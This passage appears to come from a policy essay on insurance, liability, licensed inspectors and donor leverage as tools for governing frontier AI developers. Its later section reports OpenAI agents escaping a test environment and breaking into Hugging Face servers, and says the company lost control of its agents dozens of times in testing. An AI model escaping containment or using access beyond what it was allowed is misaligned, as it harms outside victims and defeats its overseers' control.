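Suppose the insurer inspects every company that said yes and catches 80 percent of the false answers, without wrongly failing anyone. On average, 5.6 false answers remain beside the 60 true ones, so about 91 percent of the remaining yes answers are true. If it inspects only one company in four, chosen at random, it catches about 20 percent of the false answers, and the figure rises only to about 73 percent. Random inspections could do better in practice, because some companies will stop lying once they know they might be caught. Either way, the insurer is checking only whether a company ran the test, not whether the system passed or whether the test measured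 anything useful.

### Signs of box-ticking

One warning sign visible from the insurer's records alone is that nearly everyone passes. In the example, 88 percent say yes although only 60 percent run the test, and that share will approach 100 percent as rejected applicants learn what to write. A high pass rate can also mean that the practice has spread, so it is a reason to inspect but doesn't prove anything.

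Another sign is that a payer never refuses an applicant or withdraws money. Forty of these 100 companies do not run the test, so an insurer that checked carefully and acted on what it found would turn some away. The insurer's threat to refuse them may be so credible that everyone complies, but then its records should show some refusals from the early years, before applicants took the threat seriously.

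The strongest sign that a condition produces only paperwork would be that companies that pass have as many serious incidents as those that fail. Suppose a required safety test, where companies really run it, cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the insurer relies on the form alone, companies that say they run the test have a rate of about 6.6 percent, against 10 percent for those that say they don't. If it inspects them all, the rate is about 5.4 percent for those that pass and still 10 percent for those that fail. If the two groups have the same rate, either many of the answers are false or the test is useless, and inspecting a sample would help to show which.

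This sign is also the hardest to observe. With 100 customers and no inspections, the insurer should expect about six incidents a year among the 88 that said yes and one among the 12 that said no, which is far too few to compare. If everyone passes, there is no comparison group, and there are no outcomes to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even a clear difference in incident rates wouldn't prove that the safety tests caused it, since companies that run them may be more careful in other ways.

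### What weak paperwork can leave behind

Defenders of funding conditions can reply that even a poor form creates a useful record. In the example, 28 companies have put a false statement in writing. If one of them has an accident, the insurer may be able to cancel the company's policy, and a court can see that the company knew what was expected of it.

A developer that hires a safety officer to fill in the forms an insurer requires may also get someone who cares about safety and finds other things to fix. Meyer and Rowan think that people who publicly commit themselves to a rule often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Power (2021) is more hopeful in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* than in his earlier book. He argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it and may strengthen an organisation's values.

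A common practice can become a legal standard of care, the level of caution courts expect of a reasonable company. If most developers say they test for deception, a victim can more easily argue that a developer that skipped these tests was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary commitments may become enforceable in this way, and that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits.

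How much of a condition turns into paperwork depends on its details. A record helps only if the question was specific enough for an answer to be false. A developer that ran one test two years ago can truthfully say that it tests for deception, but if asked for the date, model version and result, it must either reveal that the test is old or lie. Someone with the power to act must also be able to see the record. That access gives companies a reason to write less down, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers handling cyber incidents sometimes prefer to leave findings unrecorded. A safety officer who lacks access to the model or the authority to delay a release will only fill in forms.

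The standard of care is the most valuable of these legacies, but it can also do harm. It improves safety only if courts and regulators ask whether the common practice works. Talesh found American regulators deferring to cyber insurers' practices without evidence that those practices improved security. If courts did the same with AI, a developer could show that it had taken reasonable care by running the same useless test as everyone else.

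## The case that private conditions need law behind them

Fire insurers spread building codes across America, yet many insurers today require only a questionnaire. Writers who hold a middle view attribute the difference to the laws surrounding the insurer. An insurer has a reason to demand costly precautions if courts make its customers pay for the harm those customers cause, and it has the power to demand them if customers may not operate without cover. It also needs inspectors who understand the technology and have a right to see it, and a government can license such inspectors and require companies to let them in. Even CSIS, which praised the speed of cyber insurance, proposes four government interventions to build a robust insurance market for AI.

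American factories went through this change in the 1910s, when new laws clearly assigned liability for workplace injuries to employers. Insurers then had less to gain from arguing about blame in court, and their inspectors and safety engineers worked to prevent accidents. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 through better technology and safety practices. Some of that technology would have come anyway, so insurers were probably responsible for only part of the improvement.

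### A test in two steps

Trout turned the middle view into a general model in December 2025. He did the research before joining AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, and without its funding, but the company would probably gain business if governments followed his advice.

An insurer can improve a company's precautions only if something already stops the company from taking enough care. Otherwise, the insurer may weaken those precautions through moral hazard. To that extent, Trout accepts Abraham and Schwarcz's complaint that insurers mostly repair damage that insurance has caused. But many companies are careless before they buy insurance. In the earlier example, a factory loses $100,000 a year to fire without insurance. If its owners have neglected cheap repairs, an insurer that insists on them might cut the losses to $80,000, even if the owners become a little less careful in other ways.

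Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and spending to prevent rare disasters does little to win customers. Rivals can copy the results of safety research without sharing the cost. A serious accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, yet each would rather leave prevention to the others. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect disasters that have never happened.

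Trout cites press reports of hurried safety evaluations and OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits the argument, but it doesn't measure how much more care developers ought to take.

These problems are worst for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. If a model escapes during testing and attacks strangers' computers, the victims aren't the developer's customers, so they can't respond by switching to a competitor.

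The second step is to ask whether the insurer would prevent enough losses to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He finds that specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones, and that most of the best examples are mutuals. An insurer with no competitors can also pay for prevention without fearing that the customer will switch to a rival, which would then get the benefit.

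But if courts ask only whether a developer met the industry's usual standards, a monopoly insurer can keep claims down by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

Research on pollution supports Trout's emphasis on large risks. In the studies he cites, insurance appeared to reduce catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It did little to reduce small, frequent pollution and sometimes made it worse.

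### Who would pay to prevent a catastrophe

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Liability then deters it too little, because a bankrupt company loses the same amount whether the bill is twice its assets or ten times.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. On average, the precaution saves each party 0.05 percent of what it stands to lose each year.

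| Who bears the loss | Loss in the accident | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $250 million |
| The developer | $50 billion | $25 million |
| An insurer with a $300 million limit | $300 million | $150,000 |
| An insurer with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | $1 million |
| An insurer with a $20 billion limit | $20 billion | $10 million |

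Society would gain $150 million a year after paying for the precaution, but the developer would lose $75 million by buying it. The insurer with the $300 million limit would not pay for it either. Making the precaution a condition of cover would achieve little, since no developer would spend $100 million a year to keep a policy that pays at most $300 million. A law that made the insurance compulsory would stop the developer from going without it, but the insurer would still gain only $150,000 a year by insisting on the precaution and could lose the customer to a rival that did not insist.

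The precaution would pay for itself only if someone stood to lose at least $200 billion. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total, and that about $1.1 trillion of capital backs all American property and casualty insurance. Private insurers are therefore very unlikely to take on a $200 billion risk from one developer.

These sums assume that an insurer cares only about its average loss. Insurers also try hard to avoid losses that could ruin them, and regulators make them hold capital against bad years. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would therefore probably care more about the accident than a saving of $1 million suggests. But European rules require only enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so they may not make insurers hold capital against an accident that would happen once in 1,000 years.

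Sharing the liability would change the result more. A proposal in Lawfare would hold frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not pay. Together, five developers of the size in the example could lose $250 billion, so the precaution would save the group $125 million a year. The other four could contribute $75 million towards its cost and still save money. They would have to agree on how to divide the cost, and they would need to know what the fifth developer was doing.

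The developer might pay for the precaution if it also prevented smaller accidents. Suppose it halved a 4 percent yearly chance of a $4 billion accident, which the developer could pay for in full. That would save the developer a further $80 million a year, for a total of $105 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argues for compulsory insurance in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects this kind of overlap to be common. His examples are security against theft of a model, containment during testing and closer monitoring of AI agents. The argument is weaker for a precaution such as a test for long-term deception, which may prevent few everyday accidents.

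Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the main problem in frontier AI. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay a $20 billion bill, while many start-ups could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, which seems right for people who believe they are racing to decide humanity's future. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover about that much. Even companies with net assets in the hundreds of billions might not be able to pay a $500 billion bill in full.

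### A narrow law

Trout recommends a law that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy could not contain the usual exclusions for critical infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

The law would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. A developer that insured itself this way would be moving money between its own accounts, and the captive's managers would answer to the people whose risks they were supposed to check.

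Trout contrasts this with a broad law that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell such policies, but they would mostly wait to learn the risks from claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest developers would use their captive insurers.

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell a developer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover. The law he proposes would therefore push developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If developers refused, the government could make insurers pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which sells cover that no insurer offers alone. Trout expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would.

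In the example, requiring the precaution is worth only $1 million to an insurer with a $2 billion policy, so pricing risk is not enough to make this plan work. Much of the benefit would have to come from creating an expert body that developers cannot avoid and that can inspect all of them. Trout points out that no single member would control a mutual's board. That protects the mutual from one reckless developer, but five competitors could still agree to hold one another to lax standards.

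### The nuclear precedent

In the early years of civilian nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set out who would be liable for an accident, required operators to buy insurance, and had the government cover losses above the insurers' limits. Insurers pooled their capital in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which pays for harm to the public.

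ANI's nuclear engineers inspect the plants and give each site an engineering rating. A poor rating can add a surcharge to the site's premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with the reports of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and with the industry's own private safety scores. ANI can apparently tell better plants from worse ones, although the three sources may agree partly because the inspectors look at the same records. After inflation, the most ANI will pay has hardly risen since 1957.

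In 1975, Congress added shared assessments, which require every operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance can pay. This gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. The assessments resemble the joint liability that the Lawfare proposal would impose on AI developers.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then ANI had been insuring operators for two decades, and the shared assessments had been law for four years. Nobody knows how many such accidents would have happened without them, but the assessments had not led operators to police one another. Trout thinks this is because operators owed nothing until after a disaster.

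After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators realised that the public would judge them all by the worst plant, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO grades plants and relies mainly on peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set their premiums. NEIL covers damage to the plants themselves, so its members have more reason to prevent accidents than a company whose accidents mostly hurt other people.

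INPO also had a regulator, the NRC, behind it. Trout writes that INPO once brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. The NRC could revoke a licence, so the owner could not dismiss a bad report as merely the opinion of its peers.

A shared reputation can encourage secrecy too. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose poor practices at both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Members of an AI developers' mutual might also be tempted to keep such details quiet after an accident, which is a good reason to require incident reports by law.

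American plants have become much safer since then. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while each plant's output has risen, "in no small part thanks to insurers." The evidence for that last claim is weak. Three Mile Island also brought tougher regulation and frightened managers into reforming training, and operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors. Every plant had to carry insurance and obey the NRC, so there are no uninsured plants for comparison. The record fits the middle view well, because private inspection seems to have worked best with a regulator behind it, but we can't tell from it how much insurers contributed.

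AI would also be harder to inspect than a reactor, which stays in one place and changes slowly. A developer may replace its best model within months.

### Making insurers imagine disasters

Terrorism insurance is a second precedent for government help. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks, they excluded it or raised prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress then agreed to share future terrorism losses with the industry.

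The federal government has also required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Trout's case studies suggest this could help. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, whereas business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

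Such an exercise would be cheap and could begin before anyone sold a policy. But it would improve insurers' pricing more than developers' conduct, and a frightening estimate might lead insurers to exclude AI from coverage sooner.

### A mutual for AI developers

Dattani, Trout and Kvist of AIUC proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (22 September 2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They argue that courts cannot do this work because litigation is slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

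Developers could form a mutual without waiting for a mandate. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. The harder problem is that a developer could refuse to join, save the premiums, ignore the standards and still benefit from its rivals' caution. Unless governments or large customers required membership, the mutual might attract mainly the developers that needed it least.

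The mutual was still a proposal when the article appeared. A month later, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic was not counting on any insurance it had by then to cover the worst case.

### Catastrophe bonds

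Developers could also seek cover from investors through catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay a high return, but their holders lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts the idea to AI. The developer sets up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a return, called a coupon. If the disaster happens, the company releases the money to pay for the damage.

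The essay roughly estimates that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that on top for taking such an uncertain risk, making the coupon 10 to 14 percent. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The essay suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

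The coupon would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If a careless developer paid 14 percent on $100 million of bonds and a careful one paid 10 percent, the careful one would save $4 million a year. That would pay for some cheap precautions, but it would cover the $100 million precaution in the earlier example only if each developer issued $2.5 billion of bonds. Developers would also have a reason to chase a good score on the index, so their scores might improve more than their safety.

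Investors in AI catastrophe bonds would need to know exactly what would make them lose their money. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would pay out faster but might miss a real disaster or pay out when none has happened. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was to blame but weaken each developer's reason to be careful. An AI disaster would probably also sink technology shares, so investors could lose on both at once, which is rarely a problem with hurricane bonds.

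In January 2026, neither the market nor the safety index that the essay describes existed yet. The essay suggests that testers such as METR and Apollo Research could supply the inputs for the index.

### Licensed inspectors

Governments could also leave insurers out and license private inspectors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check developers against safety standards. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should use law to build institutions that produce rules, as well as to write rules directly. One of her examples is a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete to oversee developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make certification voluntary. Developers that opted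 in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

Connecticut had gone furthest by July 2026, according to Weil. That spring it passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without giving it full immunity. California's SB 813 would have offered certified developers protection from liability, but it failed that session. Virginia told a state commission to study the idea.

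Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own competing draft bill on AI safety and security (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

Weil fears that letting developers choose and pay their own inspectors would repeat a mistake from credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around among rating agencies, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. An IVO that depends on repeat business would face the same pressure. A liability shield makes this worse, because the developer gains more from the certificate and has less to lose from an accident.

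Supporters of IVOs answer that the government could revoke the licence of any that passed developers too easily. Weil replies that officials would need the expertise to second-guess an IVO's technical judgments, and that governments turned to IVOs because they lacked that expertise. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose label has stayed credible although manufacturers pay for the tests. But people who buy a lamp look for the label because they are usually the ones it might burn, whereas many potential victims of frontier AI are not its customers.

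The nuclear industry also runs its own inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which is by most accounts strict. An operator that disliked INPO's verdict could not turn to a rival inspector, which suggests that letting companies choose their inspector weakens inspections more than letting them pay for it. A legislature that preferred IVOs to insurers could therefore assign an IVO to each developer and collect the fees itself.

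Weil would rather have insurers inspect, since they pay when their assessments are wrong. He concedes that this works only up to the amount they can pay. For larger disasters, he wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He also wants courts to punish developers after near misses, as if the catastrophe had partly happened. He would keep some public oversight of the most extreme risks.

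If laws are necessary anyway, a government could regulate developers directly. Another Lawfare article, on the role of lawsuits in governing frontier AI, tentatively prefers administrative regulation to tort law if only one can be chosen. In November, Anthropic itself asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026).

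Weil answers that officials would have less to do under an insurance system, because they would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay. That is an advantage for accidents small enough for insurers to cover. For catastrophes, the government would still need its own experts who could judge a developer's systems and order the developer to stop, as the NRC can with a reactor.

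## Do donors have any hold over frontier developers?

Donors have a hold over a frontier developer only if it wants their money, as OpenAI once did. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit research lab.

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation offered OpenAI $10 million a year for three years after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. In return, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with another director. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from OpenAI's use of the money.

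The grant was for general support, which a recipient can spend largely as it likes. The published terms did not require OpenAI to run any tests or publish any research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious work on future AI policy. The foundation would review the partnership informally each year and ask harder questions before any renewal, such as whether its involvement had changed what OpenAI did.

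Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The seat's effect is hard to judge because directors do most of their persuading in private and nobody knows what the board would have decided without him. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI had little need for the money and mainly gained the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. If so, the foundation's main source of leverage was its reputation, and it gave up that leverage when it announced the grant.

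A board seat gives limited power even when directors use it. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four had worked at Open Philanthropy. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff.

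The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, bargained for a different safeguard when they sold it to Google in January 2014. Press reports at the time said an ethics board was a condition of the sale. Google never named the board's members, and later accounts describe a single meeting. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The founders had the most leverage before they signed, when they could still have sold to someone else. Because the terms were private, outsiders could not hold Google to them either.

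### What a large gift is worth now

OpenAI says it received about $130 million in total donations as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk together gave roughly half of that. Most reports put Musk's share at $38 million, though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million.

OpenAI has since found much larger sums elsewhere. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's revenue reached about $13 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced a $122 billion funding round. Its spending has grown too. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras.

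| OpenAI's money | Open Philanthropy's $30 million as a share | Musk's $38 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All donations to the nonprofit, about $130 million | 23% | 29% |
| Revenue in 2025, about $13 billion | 0.23% | 0.29% |
| Cerebras contract, $20 billion | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| Funding round of March 2026, $122 billion | 0.025% | 0.031% |

A donor would have needed $28 billion to supply 23 percent of the March 2026 round. By late 2025, Coefficient Giving had directed a little over $4 billion in total across all its causes.

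Donors can still back a developer early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reasoned that if powerful AI came sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety. That was a good guess, made when $10 million a year could still get a funder a board seat. A donor who wants to repeat this has to identify the next frontier developer while it is small and secure rights that last after richer investors arrive. Most small labs will never have much influence, and a grant to one that does may speed up the AI race that worries the donor.

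### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to enforce the purpose of his donations. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had taken money he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth about $800 billion. The nonprofit still owned about a quarter of it. Musk's lawyer compared the business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had sued only after starting a rival AI company.

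On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust (roughly, using a charity's money for something other than its purpose) and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

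No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, any appeal would probably depend on a narrow question about timing. It also presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose.

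That seems right for a donor in Musk's position, although a more careful donor could do better with a gift agreement that states what the money is for, requires notice of any plan to change the recipient's legal form, and requires repayment if the recipient breaks the terms. The donor would then have a contract to enforce and would know when the time limit for suing had started to run. But even full repayment of $38 million would not deter a company that can raise $122 billion. To change OpenAI's conduct, Musk needed a court to order changes to the company itself.

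### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general can protect a charity's purpose without being donors. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California opened reviews. In 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and proposed a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission) controlled by the nonprofit. Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

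The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization bargained as a funder does, by withholding something OpenAI wanted until it accepted their terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

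California set out its terms in a memorandum it signed with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025). Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as giving up control of the company or moving its headquarters out of the state. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

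These are stronger governance rights than Open Philanthropy obtained, and they don't expire after three years. But they mostly determine who makes decisions about safety, rather than what those people must do. The memorandum requires no particular test and no third-party audit. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the corporate changes that require notice, but the memorandum gives those experts no right to examine a model. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up.

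Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed one of its terms. The coalition called the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues a "critical foundational requirement."

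One term gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy when it made the 2017 grant. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades this as meeting the minimum but missing the intent. The site also faults OpenAI for failing to staff the safety committee properly, but this does not breach the memorandum, which lacks a staffing requirement.

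### The terms after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

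The agents ran on experimental models, so the committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented the attack. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and it could have insisted on tighter containment, which might have prevented the attack. Either it did not do so or its demands were not enough. The attorneys general had made sure that the committee could act on safety without regard to profit, but they could not make sure that it would notice the problem in time.

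Both states then turned to their ordinary legal powers. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Delaware had done the same by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November California sued the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to control it. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

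California brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which it could also use against a developer that had never been a charity. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a year of scheduled meetings did not give the state a reliable view of what was happening inside the company.

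Still, charitable status gave outsiders far more influence over OpenAI than any gift did. It kept the nonprofit formally in control and led to a safety committee with a duty to ignore profit. Outsiders have this influence because OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Donors could ask a new lab to do the same, but they can't get the same influence over a developer that began as an ordinary company.

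### Where donors do have a hold

Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget in 2017 because OpenAI had other large sources of money. It was less comfortable with its share of other AI safety groups' budgets. It worried that a group dependent on one funder would answer mainly to that funder, and that its own advice might distort the group's work with nobody else to balance it. A funder that wants to impose conditions would see that dependence as leverage.

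The foundation's other AI grants are small by OpenAI's standards. It gave the University of California, Berkeley $2,587,634 over three years for one professor's lab to buy computing power. That is about $863,000 a year, which OpenAI took in every 35 minutes in 2025, though that much money can determine which experiments a university lab is able to run. Another grant, of $709,567, extended MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

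A donor with this much influence may still choose not to use it. Open Philanthropy also gave $2.5 million to RAND, a large research institute, to spend at its president's discretion. A funder that trusts the person in charge may get better work this way than by specifying every experiment, but it has few conditions to enforce if the work disappoints.

Other funders run programmes on a similar scale. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in early 2025, and Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, announced $10 million for 27 projects that February. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund in July. The AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropists announced in 2023, began with just over $10 million. Together these total roughly $80 million, about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's revenue in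 2025. That is enough to shape what academics and nonprofits study, and some funders also set conditions on how the work is done. Stanford, for example, required an ethics review for some of its AI grants.

Donors could also attach conditions when they pay for AI in public services. A foundation that funds a legal-aid charity's chatbot for tenants could require the charity to test it on real cases before launch and have a lawyer check risky answers. The charity would probably agree, because few others would pay for the chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model might never hear of the conditions.

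The hardest term to write in a safety grant is the one on publication. Funders normally want grantees to publish so that other researchers can check their results. But if a grantee finds a reliable way to make a popular model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing the method at once would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. The grantee could tell the developer first, wait for a fix, and then publish without the most dangerous details.

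A right to delay publication can easily be used to suppress it. A developer may call a finding hazardous because it is embarrassing, and a funder that owns shares in the developer may be inclined to agree. A sensible grant agreement would limit the delay, perhaps to 90 days, and let someone with no stake in the developer decide on any extension. It would also let the researcher say publicly that a result was being held back. These terms would place little burden on the funder, and a small research group lacks the bargaining power to refuse them.

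### When developers fund their assessors

Much of the money for checking frontier developers comes from the developers themselves or people close to them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. A separate nonprofit first managed it, but the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported the British alignment fund. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may avoid a topic that would upset the funders, even if nobody asks for that.

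Shareholders can create the same problem. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. He has since said he moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he does not profit personally when Anthropic's value rises, but his giving could still grow with it. OpenAI's nonprofit could be a much larger funder. Its quarter of the company would be worth $200 billion at an $800 billion valuation, and its board includes most of the people who direct the company.

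Funders usually begin by disclosing their personal ties to developers. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. In the same disclosure, Open Philanthropy said it relied heavily on its technical advisers when judging which labs mattered most. The disclosure allowed readers to discount the foundation's judgement but did not make that judgement more independent.

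A better safeguard is to keep donors out of decisions about who gets grants. When OpenAI gave money to the British fund in 2026, it said the fund's existing selection process would not change. This separation makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly researcher or punish a critic. It does less to limit a developer's influence over research topics, since the developer can still decide which funds to support. Pooling money from several developers helps a little, although they all have reason to dislike research that suggests the whole industry should slow down.

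METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. Philanthropic money probably does the most good here, because it lets an evaluator publish an unwelcome result without losing a customer. But METR still needs developers to give it access to their models, and it has accepted free computing credits from them. A developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. Donors can't replace that access, and their grants to an evaluator don't oblige a developer to provide it.

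## Do grant conditions change what researchers do?

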